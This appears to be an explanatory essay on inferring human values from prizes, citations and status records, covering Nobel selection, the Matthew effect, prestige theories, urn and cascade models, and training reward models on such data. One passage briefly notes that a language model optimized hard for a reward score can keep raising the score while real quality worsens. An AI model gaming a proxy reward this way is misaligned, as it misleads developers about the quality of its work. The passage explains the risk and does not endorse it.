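# Inferring what humans value from prizes, honors and status signals

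## Prizes, honors and popularity as evidence of what people value

Esteem is the good opinion that others hold of a person or a work. A recognition record is any stored trace of esteem, such as a list of prizewinners, a citation count or a vote total. Sociologists have long studied these records to learn how science and other fields reward their members. AI developers are now interested in them too, because a system that learns from human judgments needs a large supply of them. The difficulty for both groups is that a recognition record may reflect earlier fame, useful connections and the choices of the few people who had the power to decide, as well as what people value.

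Suppose a machine has to infer what a society values from a list of Nobel laureates, sorted by year and field. *The Nobel Prize*, from Nobel Prize Outreach, counts 633 awards to 1,026 people and organizations between 1901 and 2025. Physics has 230 laureates and peace has 143, economics has none before 1969, and mathematics has no category. The machine might conclude that the society ranks physics above peace, began to value economics in the late 1960s and cares little for mathematics.

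The Nobel categories and the number of laureates in each don't show how much people value those fields. Alfred Nobel's will created prizes in the fields that had most occupied him, and Sweden's central bank added economics to mark its three-hundredth anniversary. Physics has more laureates than peace mainly because juries have split the physics prize more often. The 119 physics prizes have gone to 230 laureates, and the 106 peace prizes to 143. The prize money would also mislead a machine trying to infer what people value. The Associated Press' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026) gives the sum as 12 million Swedish kronor, about $1.2 million, however many people share it. A physicist who wins alone therefore receives three times as much as one who splits the prize equally with two colleagues, regardless of how highly people value their work.

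### Three readings of one list

The list of Nobel laureates could record the public's values. Nobel's will reserved the money for those who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind", which sounds like a standard most people could accept. But the list can reveal public values only if the juries judged merit well, where merit is how well a person or work meets the standard a prize is meant to apply. The public must also share that standard and the juries' understanding of it.

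The peace prize casts doubt on that second condition. In 2026 it went to Navanethem Pillay, a South African human rights lawyer who had chaired a United Nations commission that found Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. As Cox (2026) reported in *Two Women Won Nobel Prizes in 2026. The Gender Gap Persists*, the UN secretary-general praised the choice, Israel's prime minister said the committee had "lost its moral compass", and the US president called the decision disgraceful. These three reactions don't measure public opinion, and each official had a stake in the matter, but a machine given only Pillay's name would have no evidence that anyone disagreed.

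A safer inference is that the list reflects the values of those who award the prizes. For physics and chemistry, they are a small group. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process* describes how they choose. Each September, committees of about five members, plus a few co-opted ones, invite thousands of selected professors and other scholars to propose names. Nobody may nominate themselves or send in a proposal uninvited. The committees consult outside experts and recommend winners. The Academy's physics and chemistry sections discuss the recommendations and may ask for changes, and then the Academy's members vote. Only Swedish members and foreign members living in Sweden may vote, and they must be present. Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences* puts the Swedish membership at about 440. The Academy keeps the nominations and discussions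 secret for fifty years, so outsiders cannot see the reasons for a decision until long after it is announced.

The list may also largely reflect who was already known. A gatekeeper is a person or body, such as an editor, nominator or jury, that decides who can be recognized, and many of the Nobel Prize's gatekeepers hold that role because they were recognized earlier. Members enter the Academy on the strength of their research reputation. Under the physics rules that Nobel Prize Outreach publishes, past physics laureates and tenured physics professors at Nordic universities have a standing right to nominate. These rules do no harm if nominators look only at merit, but if nominators show homophily, the tendency to choose people like oneself in country, gender, school or field, each round of winners helps to pick a next round that resembles it.

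These readings can all be partly true of the same list, and one statistic can fit several of them. Fewer than 4 percent of the science Nobels have gone to women, according to Prensa Libre's *30 premios en 125 años* (2026). A machine that took the list for public opinion would infer that the public thinks little of women's science, while one that took it for the jury's opinion would attribute the gap to the jury. The specialists in the article point to a third explanation, the barriers that women meet long before any committee considers them. The list of winners alone cannot show which account is right. That also requires knowing who was eligible, who was nominated, and how people of equal merit but unequal fame fared.

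### Who decides in each kind of record

The Nobel Prize is an expert award, meaning that a body with knowledge of a field picks winners by a stated standard. A government or sovereign, often with advisers, decides who receives official honors such as knighthoods, state orders and medals. A popularity signal is a count of the small choices that thousands or millions of people make, without a jury, to cite, vote for or like something.

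Official honors are the hardest of these to read as evidence of merit, because the giver has its own interests. In an essay on how prestige arises, Samo Burja describes an honor as a transaction in which giver and recipient together claim that the recipient deserves standing and that the giver has the authority to grant it. The audience then accepts or ignores the claim. For example, Elizabeth I gave titles to Francis Drake and John Hawkins, former pirates who had harassed the Spanish, and those titles are good evidence of what the English crown wanted done at sea. Burja also traces most prestige in any society back to its rulers, but he supports this with selected historical cases and no systematic evidence, so it is better treated as a hypothesis.

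Coerced praise limits what a machine can infer from status. Prestige is high standing that others grant freely, not standing gained by force. Soviet scholars hailed Stalin as a genius in field after field because refusing was dangerous, and a machine that had only the text could not tell their praise from sincere praise.

Mass signals such as citation counts are more democratic than prizes in one respect, since no committee can veto a citation. But people can cite only what an editor has published and what they have come across. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), cites a finding that any one chemist reads only about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In a survey of psychologists, the authors' identity guided 15 to 23 percent of decisions about what to read. There the psychologists used an author's name as a status signal, a visible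 mark from which others infer standing. Every citation count therefore depends partly on whose work people read in the first place.

### The Matthew effect and the forty-first chair

Merton's essay remains the starting point for the view that recognition brings more recognition. It draws on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's long interviews with American Nobel laureates. They repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit for a contribution and unknown scientists too little for a comparable one. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. He thought the laureates were more believable than the victims of this injustice would have been, because the laureates had gained from it.

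To show such an effect, one has to hold merit constant, so Merton looked at joint papers, where the coauthors did the same work, and at discoveries that two people made independently. His later essay *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) describes two papers that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby published back to back in one journal issue. They had done all the work together, and they alternated the order of their names. The paper with Lewontin's name first collected about 525 citations, and the one with Hubby's first collected about 310. Lewontin and Hubby blamed the Matthew effect, since Lewontin was much better known among the population geneticists who read the papers. The comparison isn't perfect, because Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's reported the findings, which some readers may have needed more.

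Merton's 1968 essay is another example. It appeared under his name alone, and he has received most of the credit for the idea. In 1973 he wrote that the essay had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's material that it should have carried both their names.

The general process behind such cases is cumulative advantage, in which past recognition raises the chance of further recognition at equal merit. Merton's 1988 account adds that recognition brings equipment, able students and time for research, which can improve a scientist's later work. This makes it harder to tell whether later honors reflect merit or earlier recognition. Merton reports that 34 of 55 American laureates had worked as young scientists under earlier laureates. Connections or good training could explain this. Merton favored training, because the laureates said they had learned from their mentors which problems were worth attacking.

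Advantage does not grow without limit, either. Merton observes that Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller had gathered only about a third of the American laureates, though a self-feeding process should have given them nearly all, and infers that other forces must counteract it. The evidence from careers is also mixed. Merton cites a 1982 study of chemists and biochemists, which found that the gap in publications widened as a cohort aged but the gap in citations did not.

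Even if every jury were perfectly fair, prizes would also miss some people as good as the winners, because the number of places is fixed. Merton calls this problem the forty-first chair. The French Academy has forty seats, and he imagines a forty-first for people who never held one, such as Descartes, Pascal, Molière, Rousseau, Flaubert and Proust. Some exclusions of this kind are errors of judgment, but Merton thinks more of them happen because a talented generation has more people of that quality than there are places. The Nobel Prize, with at most three winners a year in each science, has left out Dmitri Mendeleev, who devised the periodic table, and Oswald Avery, who helped to show that genes consist of DNA.

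Merton thought that Nobel juries seldom honored poor work, and that nearly all their mistakes were failures to honor work that deserved it. If so, winning a Nobel is fairly good evidence of merit by the jury's standard, but not winning is very weak evidence of a lack of merit.

### From recorded esteem to a reward model

That asymmetry matters once a developer turns a recognition record into training data. A language model, an AI system that writes text, can give many answers to the same request. Its developers want it to give the better answers more often, but nobody can write a formula for "better". So they collect preference pairs, each of which is two items with a label marking which one somebody preferred. They use many thousands of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to give any single item a score.

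The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives item A the score a and item B the score b, the formula sets the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

With a = 2 and b = 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if the person preferred B. Training adjusts the scores, pair after pair, to minimize the total penalty.

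The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers care about. If the language model is optimized hard enough for the score, the score can keep rising while what the developers care about stops improving or gets worse.

The formula does not capture why people chose as they did. If two essays are equally good but 73 percent of readers pick the one by a famous author, the best-fitting scores will be one point apart, the same gap as if readers had picked it for its quality. A developer who used citation counts to compare the two halves of Lewontin and Hubby's joint project would label one half as better than the other. Ranking Nobel Prize winners above everyone else would place Mendeleev, who never won, below every chemist who did.

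Developers still have reasons to use such data. Hiring people to compare answers costs money and yields quick opinions from a few raters, whereas records of esteem already exist because people made them for their own purposes. These records are also plentiful. One tally that Merton quotes covers nineteen million scientific articles from two decades, and researchers have begun to train reward models on citation data of this sort. Records of esteem also combine the views of many people over years, so a hasty first verdict has time to change. They are less informative when later judges follow earlier ones, since a thousand citations that copy one another carry far less information than a thousand independent opinions.

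Even a record free of all these distortions would contain only preferences, which are not values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking leaves out most of what went into it. Someone who thinks one novel braver and another more beautiful may have no common scale for the two, but a preference pair must have a winner, and a reward model turns that choice into a number. People can also prefer things they have no good reason to want, and a theory concerned only with satisfying preferences provides no grounds for objecting. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. It still accepts learned rewards in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against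 each other. A physics jury looking for the most important discovery comes fairly close to that condition, while a count of likes is much further from it because people click the same button out of agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend.

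## What theory says recognition can and cannot reveal

How much an outsider can learn about merit from a record of recognition depends on why people esteem one another, and theorists disagree about the reasons.

### Why esteem might track skill

The best-known argument that esteem carries information comes from the study of human evolution. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue that natural selection favored people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them. Watching from a distance teaches little about a skill as complicated as hunting, so learners also came to flatter and defer to good hunters in return for time in their company. On this theory, prestige is deference that people freely give in return for access to someone worth learning from. Once enough people defer, newcomers can take a shortcut by first copying whoever already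 receives the most deference.

A machine that reads a recognition record is in much the same position as the newcomer. The shortcut works as long as most of the deference comes from people who have judged for themselves. But each newcomer who uses it adds deference without adding a judgment, so it becomes less informative as more people use it.

The field evidence is mixed. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed nearly twenty years of research on the theory and found it hard to say whether prestigious people are more skilled. In one of the better tests, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues used rankings of photographs to measure the prestige of hunters among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and then measured the hunters' abilities. The more prestigious hunters had better aim, pulled a bow harder and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no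 sharper. Other tests measured skill by reputation. In Fiji, Henrich and Henrich found that women known for wisdom also knew more about medicinal plants, but they measured that knowledge by counting how many people called each woman an expert, so the result links two reputations and doesn't show that the women knew more.

Prestige can also outlast the usefulness of a skill. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, von Rueden and colleagues found that good hunters still earned respect, but influence over village disputes was associated with schooling and fluent Spanish. The researchers suspected that the respect was left over from older values, in which case a machine that learned from it would pick up what the village used to need.

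In the laboratory, people have followed prestige even when they had better information. In an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, described by Jiménez and Mesoudi, participants designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. They could see how long other players had looked at each of four designs, and they tended to copy those viewed longest. In the third season they could also see each design's score, but they still relied on attention about as much as on scores, even though attention was unrelated to success in this game. This was a single experiment, and two seasons without scores may have trained participants to watch attention.

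Verpooten and Dewitte showed portraits to laypeople and art experts, and told some of them that the pictures belonged to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name made little difference to the laypeople but raised the experts' appreciation. A jury of specialists may therefore respond more strongly than the public to the status signals of its own field.

### Esteem and what people do with it

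A second argument for taking esteem seriously is that it works as an incentive. Social theorists had long wondered who would enforce a norm such as keeping the streets clean, since praising and scolding the neighbors takes effort. Brennan and Pettit (2000), in *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, reply that nobody has to make the effort, because people care what others think of them and others form opinions without trying. A neighbor who sees someone drop litter punishes them slightly just by seeing it.

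Brennan and Pettit point out that esteem is involuntary, which matters for inference. People cannot decide to think well of a colleague in exchange for a favor, any more than they can decide to find a joke funny. Genuine esteem is therefore a response to how the person appears.

Recognition records, however, show how people act on their esteem, and people can choose how to act. Brennan and Pettit list three services that people can give or withhold at will: attention to someone's work, testimony in its favor, and association, as when an Academy Award winner names a person as vital to the film. A nomination letter is testimony, and a citation combines attention with testimony. People can trade these services, and the trade need not be cynical. A scientist may sincerely admire a colleague and praise her work often, but would drift toward other colleagues if she never returned the praise. Praise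 can therefore be sincere and still depend on whether it is returned. In their later book, *The Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit name performance, publicity and presentation as the things that determine how much esteem people enjoy, and of these only performance comes close to merit.

Esteem also depends on how people compare with those around them, so a record of praise is limited evidence of what they value, even when everyone is sincere. In a town where nearly all dog owners clean up after their dogs, doing so earns no admiration, but failing to do it earns a good deal of contempt. An owner who cleans up is admired in a town where few others bother. Counting compliments would therefore make the dirtier town appear to care more about clean pavements. Similarly, there may be no medal for ordinary honesty simply because honesty is common.

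### How standing parts from quality

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was less inclined to see esteem as a response to real qualities. In *Symbolic capital and social classes*, Bourdieu (2013) argues that any difference others recognize as legitimate works as a kind of capital, which he calls symbolic capital, and brings its owner profit and power. His example is the Parisian salons in Marcel Proust's novels. A salon's prestige depends on whom it turns away and on the quality of its guests, but guests are judged by which other salons invite them. An outsider with complete guest lists could therefore rank every salon and guest without learning anything about their conversation.

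Bourdieu thinks the circle depends on things outside it. The duchess's standing rests on castles, land, titles and degrees, which admirers take for natural distinction. People then rank one another mostly according to who already has such goods, which helps keep the distribution as it is. He also observes that the same trait, such as a fat body or abstaining from alcohol, can be valued in one society or period and looked down on in another. On this view, a recognition record is good evidence of who holds what position and which marks a society currently respects, but weak evidence that those marks deserve respect. Bourdieu's essay is a theoretical argument, though, and the Hadza results show that at least some prestige rests on abilities researchers can test, such as skill with a bow.

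The American sociologist Joel Podolny applied a related idea to markets in *A Status-Based Model of Market Competition* (1992). He defines a producer's status as the degree to which others in the market think its product is better than its competitors', and he assumes only a "loose linkage" between that perception and actual quality. Status affects a producer's costs and revenues, so two firms that make equally good products can face different terms. *The importance of status in markets* (2012) reports that the idea had by then prompted more than 160 articles in leading management and sociology journals, and that status affects even how good people think a product is.

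Status can also produce the quality it is supposed to indicate. In Podolny's example, reported in the Harvard Gazette (2003), high-status racing teams get new engine suppliers that might make their cars faster before low-status teams can. A researcher who later found that status and speed were correlated might wrongly conclude that spectators had judged the teams well from the start.

*Why the Best Firms Charge Less* (Cantillan, 2026) introduces Podolny's model by asking why the leading firm doesn't take over the whole market if high status lowers costs and raises revenue. Podolny answers that a firm's status also depends on whom it deals with. *Status Signals* recounts that elite jewelers were reluctant to sell turquoise despite strong demand, and that leading investment banks shunned junk bonds for years despite the potential profits. A firm that served everyone would lose the status that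 gave it the advantage. This risk is one candidate for the counteracting force that Merton inferred when he noticed that the top universities had not gathered nearly all the laureates.

### Two equal candidates and an urn

In *Forms of Capital*, Bourdieu calls the social world "accumulated history". A simple probability model, the Pólya urn, shows how much such history alone can affect who wins awards. Ana and Ben are equally good scientists. An urn holds one red ball for Ana and one blue ball for Ben. For each award, someone draws a ball at random, gives the award to the scientist with that color, and returns the ball with another of the same color.

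Ana has a 1/2 chance of the first award. If she wins it, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so her chance of the second is 2/3, and if she wins again, her chance of the third is 3/4. Her chance of winning all three is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the 1/8 that fair coin flips would give.

For a longer series, take any particular order of n awards in which Ana wins k and Ben wins the rest. Multiplying the chances step by step gives

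P(one particular order) = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. The number of different orders with k wins for Ana is n! / (k! (n − k)!). Multiplying the two gives

P(Ana wins exactly k of n) = 1 / (n + 1)

The probability doesn't depend on k, so every split is equally likely. After 100 awards, a record of 97 to 3 is as probable as 50 to 50. As the awards continue, Ana's share settles toward a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that one of the two scientists holds at least 80 of the first 100 awards is 42 in 101, or about 42 percent. If fair coin flips decided the awards, that chance would be about one in a billion. So a lopsided record, even a stable one, doesn't prove a difference in merit.

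Even a longer list of winners would not settle the matter. Imagine a second world without any feedback, in which Ana's merit relative to Ben's gives her a fixed chance q of winning each award. Before the first award, q is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The probability of a particular order of winners is the average of q^k (1 − q)^(n − k) over all values of q, which is again k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!. Every possible list of winners therefore has the same probability in both worlds, so no statistical test on the list can distinguish them, even though merit explains the whole record in the second world and none of it in the first.

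The inference is still unreliable if merit has a small effect on the draws. Suppose Ana is slightly better, so each of her balls is 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as each of Ben's. After a thousand awards, Ben will still be ahead about a third of the time. If the process runs long enough, Ana's share approaches 100 percent, which greatly exaggerates her 10 percent advantage.

Real juries consider more than earlier awards, but the urn model gives a useful baseline for how unequal a record of awards could become if merit had no effect.

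### Votes that follow votes

The people in the urn model don't reason at all, but a second model reaches a similar result with people who reason perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide one after another and see what earlier people did but not why. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model of herd behavior.

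Suppose jurors vote in turn on which of two papers is better, and each paper is equally likely to be the better one. Each juror reads both papers and forms a private impression that is right two times out of three, so an impression in favor of paper A doubles the odds that A is better. The first juror votes for the paper that seemed better. If the second juror's impression agrees with that vote, the count becomes two to zero. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and the second juror follows their own impression.

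Suppose the first two jurors have voted for A. The third juror knows that two impressions favored A, which makes the odds four to one in A's favor. Even if the third juror privately prefers B, the odds only fall to two to one, so the sensible vote is still A. The fourth juror knows that the third would have voted for A either way, so learns nothing from that vote and faces the same choice. Every juror from then on votes for A. This is an information cascade, in which people's actions no longer depend on their private information. If the first two votes split, they cancel out and the third juror is in the same position as the first, so a cascade begins once one paper leads by two votes.

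The chance of locking in on the worse paper follows from looking at jurors in pairs. Both are right with probability 4/9, both are wrong with probability 1/9, and otherwise they split and the process starts again. So

P(wrong cascade) = (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people flip a coin instead, which makes their votes less informative and raises the figure to 2/7.

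A cascade picks the wrong winner one time in five, compared with one in three for a single juror, so winning one is some evidence of merit. The size of the majority is almost no evidence, because on average only 3.6 votes reflect private impressions before later jurors start following the earlier votes, whether ten people vote or ten million. Five jurors voting in secret would be wrong 21 percent of the time, which is nearly as good as a cascade of any length, and 101 would be wrong less than 0.1 percent of the time.

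Long cascades are also fragile, unlike the record in the urn, which becomes harder to overturn with each award. A cascade rests on a few early impressions, and the people in it know that, so a modest piece of public news can reverse it. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain fads this way. They also show that mistakes get locked in because later people see earlier people's choices but not their private information. If they could see both, a long enough run of contrary evidence would correct the mistake. Published reviews are therefore more useful than vote totals, provided the reviewers write what they thought before looking at the total. According to a later survey of this research, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), learning from others can either pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether.

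The model applies only when there is a fact for the jurors to be right or wrong about. Neill, in *Cascade Effects*, considers it clearly appropriate for cases such as investment, where one choice is objectively correct. There is also a correct answer about which of two experiments will replicate, but there may be none about which of two novels is more moving. If there is none, a cascade can't be wrong in the same sense, though it can still hide what most readers would have preferred on their own.

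### One prize list, two explanations

These accounts suggest writing the recognition that a person receives as a sum:

recognition = a × merit + b × past recognition + c × connections + noise

The weights a, b and c are how much each ingredient counts, and noise covers everything else, from a juror's mood to the competition that year. Whether prizes reflect merit depends on the size of a compared with b and c. A prize list can't reveal this, as the following invented example with two rules shows. The first rule counts only merit (a = 1, b = c = 0), and the second gives merit no weight (a = 0, b = c = 1/2).

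| Candidate | Merit | Past recognition | Connections | Score, merit only | Score, merit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| David | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Elif | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Femi | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The two rules, and any mixture of them, produce the same scores and therefore the same ranking. A reward model trained on preference pairs from either jury would learn the same thing. This happens because the good candidates in the example also have earlier honors and useful friends. The same is roughly true of real candidates, since good work attracts both. Only a candidate such as Grace, who has a merit of 8 but scores of 2 for past recognition and connections, would reveal the weights, because the first jury would place her second and the second jury would place her last.

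The table makes the problem easier than it is in practice because it includes a column for merit. Real analysts have no such column and usually substitute citations or expert ratings, which are themselves records of recognition and may contain the same b and c.

However, relying on past recognition needn't distort a ranking. Suppose this year's recognition is a × merit + b × last year's recognition, with b below 1. If merit stays constant, recognition settles at a × merit / (1 − b). A jury with a = 1/2 and b = 1/2 therefore eventually reaches the same scores as one with a = 1 and b = 0. It relies heavily on reputation, but old mistakes fade because it judges merit afresh each year. Mistakes persist in the urn because nobody adds fresh judgment.

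### Goals and errors

Suppose researchers found the weights, and b, the weight on fame, was large. Two explanations would still be possible. The jury may want to honor merit but be misled by fame, or it may want to honor famous people and be succeeding. A system meant to serve the jury's values should correct for fame in the first case and reward it in the second.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior alone can't settle what a person wants. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observed behavior is p(R). Any R is compatible with any behavior, because some planner could produce that behavior regardless of R. Observing behavior therefore can't rule out any goal.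 More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The starkest case comes from reversing both parts. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

A jury that values merit and pursues it fairly well behaves exactly like one that hates merit and acts against its own wishes to the same degree. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second description, even though it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and reversing both the jury's values and how it acts on them takes only two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the program's length. Other absurd descriptions are also short, such as one in which a person wants nothing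 and just follows a list of actions.

They also argue that a sensible account of human goals and biases is probably longer than the absurd ones, since it would have to state, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is open to doubt, because a very long account can still be the shortest one that generates human behavior. But even if the sensible account were the shortest, the reversed account would be about as short.

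Someone who wants to build a system that promotes what the jury cares about has to decide whether the jury's taste for fame is a value or a mistake, even though predicting next year's laureates doesn't require that decision. This answers a possible objection that the argument proves too much, because a physicist could also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways.

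Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's goals and errors, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A prize's stated standard can serve as one. If the rules promise to reward the most important discovery, an observer can reasonably treat the influence of a famous name as an error. A like button has no stated standard, so an observer has less basis for deciding what counts as a mistake. Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem either. In a study by Slovic and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one option.

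### What would separate the terms

The weights are easier to find than the goals behind them, but finding them takes more than a list of winners. The most direct method is to vary recognition at random. If a lottery gives a candidate one extra point of recognition, the two juries that settled at the same scores will behave differently. The jury with b = 0 will ignore the gift the following year, while the jury with b = 1/2 will pass on half a point, then a quarter, and so on. Researchers can also use random gifts to distinguish the urn from the world of fixed merit, because an extra red ball raises Ana's later chances only if there is feedback. They can make the same distinction by restarting the same contest many times, as in the music-market experiments. Where nobody can run a lottery, researchers look for natural situations that resemble one, such as candidates falling just above or just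 below a cutoff.

A second method compares candidates who have the same merit but different fame or connections. Its reliability depends on how well merit is matched. Citation counts can be a poor basis for matching scientists because citations are themselves a form of recognition. If they favor the famous, the less famous of two equally cited scientists has probably done the better work. Comparisons are most reliable when the work is identical, as when editors send the same manuscript to different referees under different authors' names.

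When judging is blind, jurors can't respond to an author's past recognition or connections, so the gap between blind and named scores measures the effect of the name. In small fields jurors often guess the author, which makes the measured gap too small. Earlier recognition can also improve the work itself, through the resources Merton described, and a blind jury will count that improvement as merit.

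## Who wins scientific prizes: evidence from prize and nomination records

Scientific juries don't choose winners at random, and they nearly always know the candidates' names. Most research on who wins therefore relies on records such as lists of winners, old nominations and winners' biographies. These records can show who nominated whom, who trained whom and what kind of home a laureate grew up in. The patterns are often strong, but many of them can result from favoritism, good training or unequal access to science.

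### Repeat winners

*Scientific prize network predicts who pushes the boundaries of science* (Ma and Uzzi, 2018) covers 3,062 scientific prizes and their 10,455 winners over more than a century. The number of prizes has roughly doubled every 25 years, and juries now award more than 350 a year, up from about 20 a century ago. Despite this growth, many prizes go to the same people. Of the winners, 64.1 percent had at least two different prizes, 13.7 percent had five or more, and some had more than 20. Prizes have become more concentrated since 1985, with fewer scientists winning a larger share of them.

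Scientists could win repeatedly because their work is outstanding, even if each jury decides independently. They could also do so because they are famous and juries copy one another, or because universities give a few people much better laboratories. Part of the rise after 1985 may also have come from growth in the number of prizes. If prizes multiply faster than serious candidates, the average winner collects more of them, whatever the juries' motives.

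The number of prizes per winner follows a nearly exponential distribution, so roughly 60 percent of the scientists who reach any given number of prizes go on to win another. In a Pólya urn model, the chance of winning another prize rises with each prize won. The flat rate is only weak evidence against cumulative advantage, because retirement and death lower the rate for scientists with many prizes. The first prize may also give the biggest boost, which data on winners alone can't show.

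Most prizes aren't won in a set order either. When many scientists have won the same two prizes, usually about half won one first and half won the other first. The John Bates Clark Medal, for economists under forty who work in the United States, seems to be an exception, often coming before a Nobel. Ma and Uzzi count 12 Nobel laureates among 23 of its medalists. The Clark jury may recognize talent early, or the medal may attract the Nobel committee's attention.

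The number of prizes a scientist can win also depends on the field. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The “Missing Nobels”*, found that physics, the life sciences and mathematics have many top prizes for their size, while computer science, engineering, psychology and the social sciences have few. Only three of the 99 top prizes are for scientists early in their careers. A machine that judged scientists by counting their prizes would therefore rate an established physicist above an equally good engineer or a brilliant early-career scientist.

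### Who nominated whom

The Nobel archives record nominees who did not win, whom lists of winners leave out. Gallotti and De Domenico (2019), in *Effects of homophily and academic reputation in the nomination and selection of Nobel laureates*, analyzed about 17,000 nominations from 1901 to 1965, involving almost 12,000 people across all five original prizes.

The nominators strongly favored their compatriots. The share of nominations that stayed within one country was 38 percentage points higher than would be expected if nominators had ignored nationality (a modularity of 0.38). The gap was largest in literature and medicine, at 44 points, and smallest in physics, at 28.

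National loyalty could explain this, but so could familiarity, since people know the colleagues they meet and the work they can read in their own language. Gallotti and De Domenico leave the question open. A country with few laboratories would also have few nominators and few strong candidates. Whatever the reason, the committees influence the result when they decide whom to invite to nominate. The mix of nominees' countries tended to change most in the years when the mix of nominators' countries did.

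The Second World War greatly affected the nominations. Between 1936, the year after Nazi Germany passed its race laws, and 1948, the number of German nominators fell sharply. The number of French nominators also fell and the number of Americans rose, while British and Swedish numbers showed no clear change. Gallotti and De Domenico interpret the German decline as political exclusion. But their data cover only nominations, so they can't show how many Germans the committees didn't invite and how many were invited but didn't nominate. In 1937, Hitler barred Germans from accepting Nobel Prizes. American science grew stronger, partly because many scientists had fled Europe, but a machine that counted nominations could not separate that growth from the change in who was nominating.

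Candidates backed by a past laureate in their first year as nominees were on average three and a half times as likely to win as other candidates. Candidates without a laureate's backing needed about 2.75 times as many first-year nominations to have the same chance of winning.

Gallotti and De Domenico conclude that the committees gave laureates' opinions extra weight. That would be favoritism if laureates nominated their friends. But laureates may also be better judges or have trained unusually good students, and then their candidates would win more often even if the committees didn't know who had nominated whom. Laureates are also unlikely to nominate someone whose work never reaches them.

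### A biased procedure that still finds talent

To see how these tendencies combine, Gallotti and De Domenico built a simulation. Each new candidate has a merit score s between 0 and 1, along with traits such as gender or country. A nominator supports the candidate if

B × s + (1 − B) × S ≥ H

where S is the similarity between nominator and candidate, from 0 to 1, B is the weight on merit, and H is the bar to clear. In the version about gender, B is 0.2 and H is 0.18. If the candidate has the same gender as the nominator, S is 1, the left side is at least 0.8, and the nominator supports everyone. If the genders differ, S is 0, and the candidate needs a merit of at least 0.9.

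With only male nominators, the men who get support have an average merit of 0.5, and the women 0.95. If equal numbers of men and women apply, supported candidates average 0.54, compared with 0.50 if only men apply. A biased procedure can therefore improve its selection by admitting outsiders, and Gallotti and De Domenico consider the process potentially very efficient at finding good laureates. The improvement in this example is modest, though, and nominators who supported the same number of people on merit alone would reach an average of 0.725.

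The same procedure can keep a dominant group in place for a long time. In another simulation, all the original nominators are men, and a candidate's chance of a prize is proportional to the nominations received. Men win every prize at first, and then their share falls. It falls more slowly when recent laureates automatically become nominators, as they do in the Nobel system, and faster when the system favors younger nominators. This result held for a wide range of settings, but the settings are not estimates of how real nominators behave, so the simulation does not measure how much the rule has prolonged one group's dominance in practice.

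If real nominators behaved this way, a prize would be stronger evidence of merit when it went to someone from a group that rarely wins. A reward model that treated all laureates alike would not account for this difference.

### One family tree

Gallotti and De Domenico studied nominations, but laureates are also linked by training. Tol (2024), in *The Nobel family*, traced the teachers of 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, then those teachers' teachers, and so on. He could place 696 of them in a single academic family tree, and 668 descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel best known for opposing the use of empirical evidence in medicine.

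Tol's tree doesn't show whether laureates are unusually well connected, because it has no comparison group of ordinary academics. Many of them would probably fit into the tree too. Tol kept adding ancestors until a laureate joined the main tree, which goes back 33 generations to Erasmus. If every scholar had two mentors, a scientist today would have 1,024 places to fill in the tenth generation back, and early modern Europe had few professors to fill them. Tol's main source, a database edited by volunteers, covers prominent researchers better than obscure ones, which would complicate any comparison.

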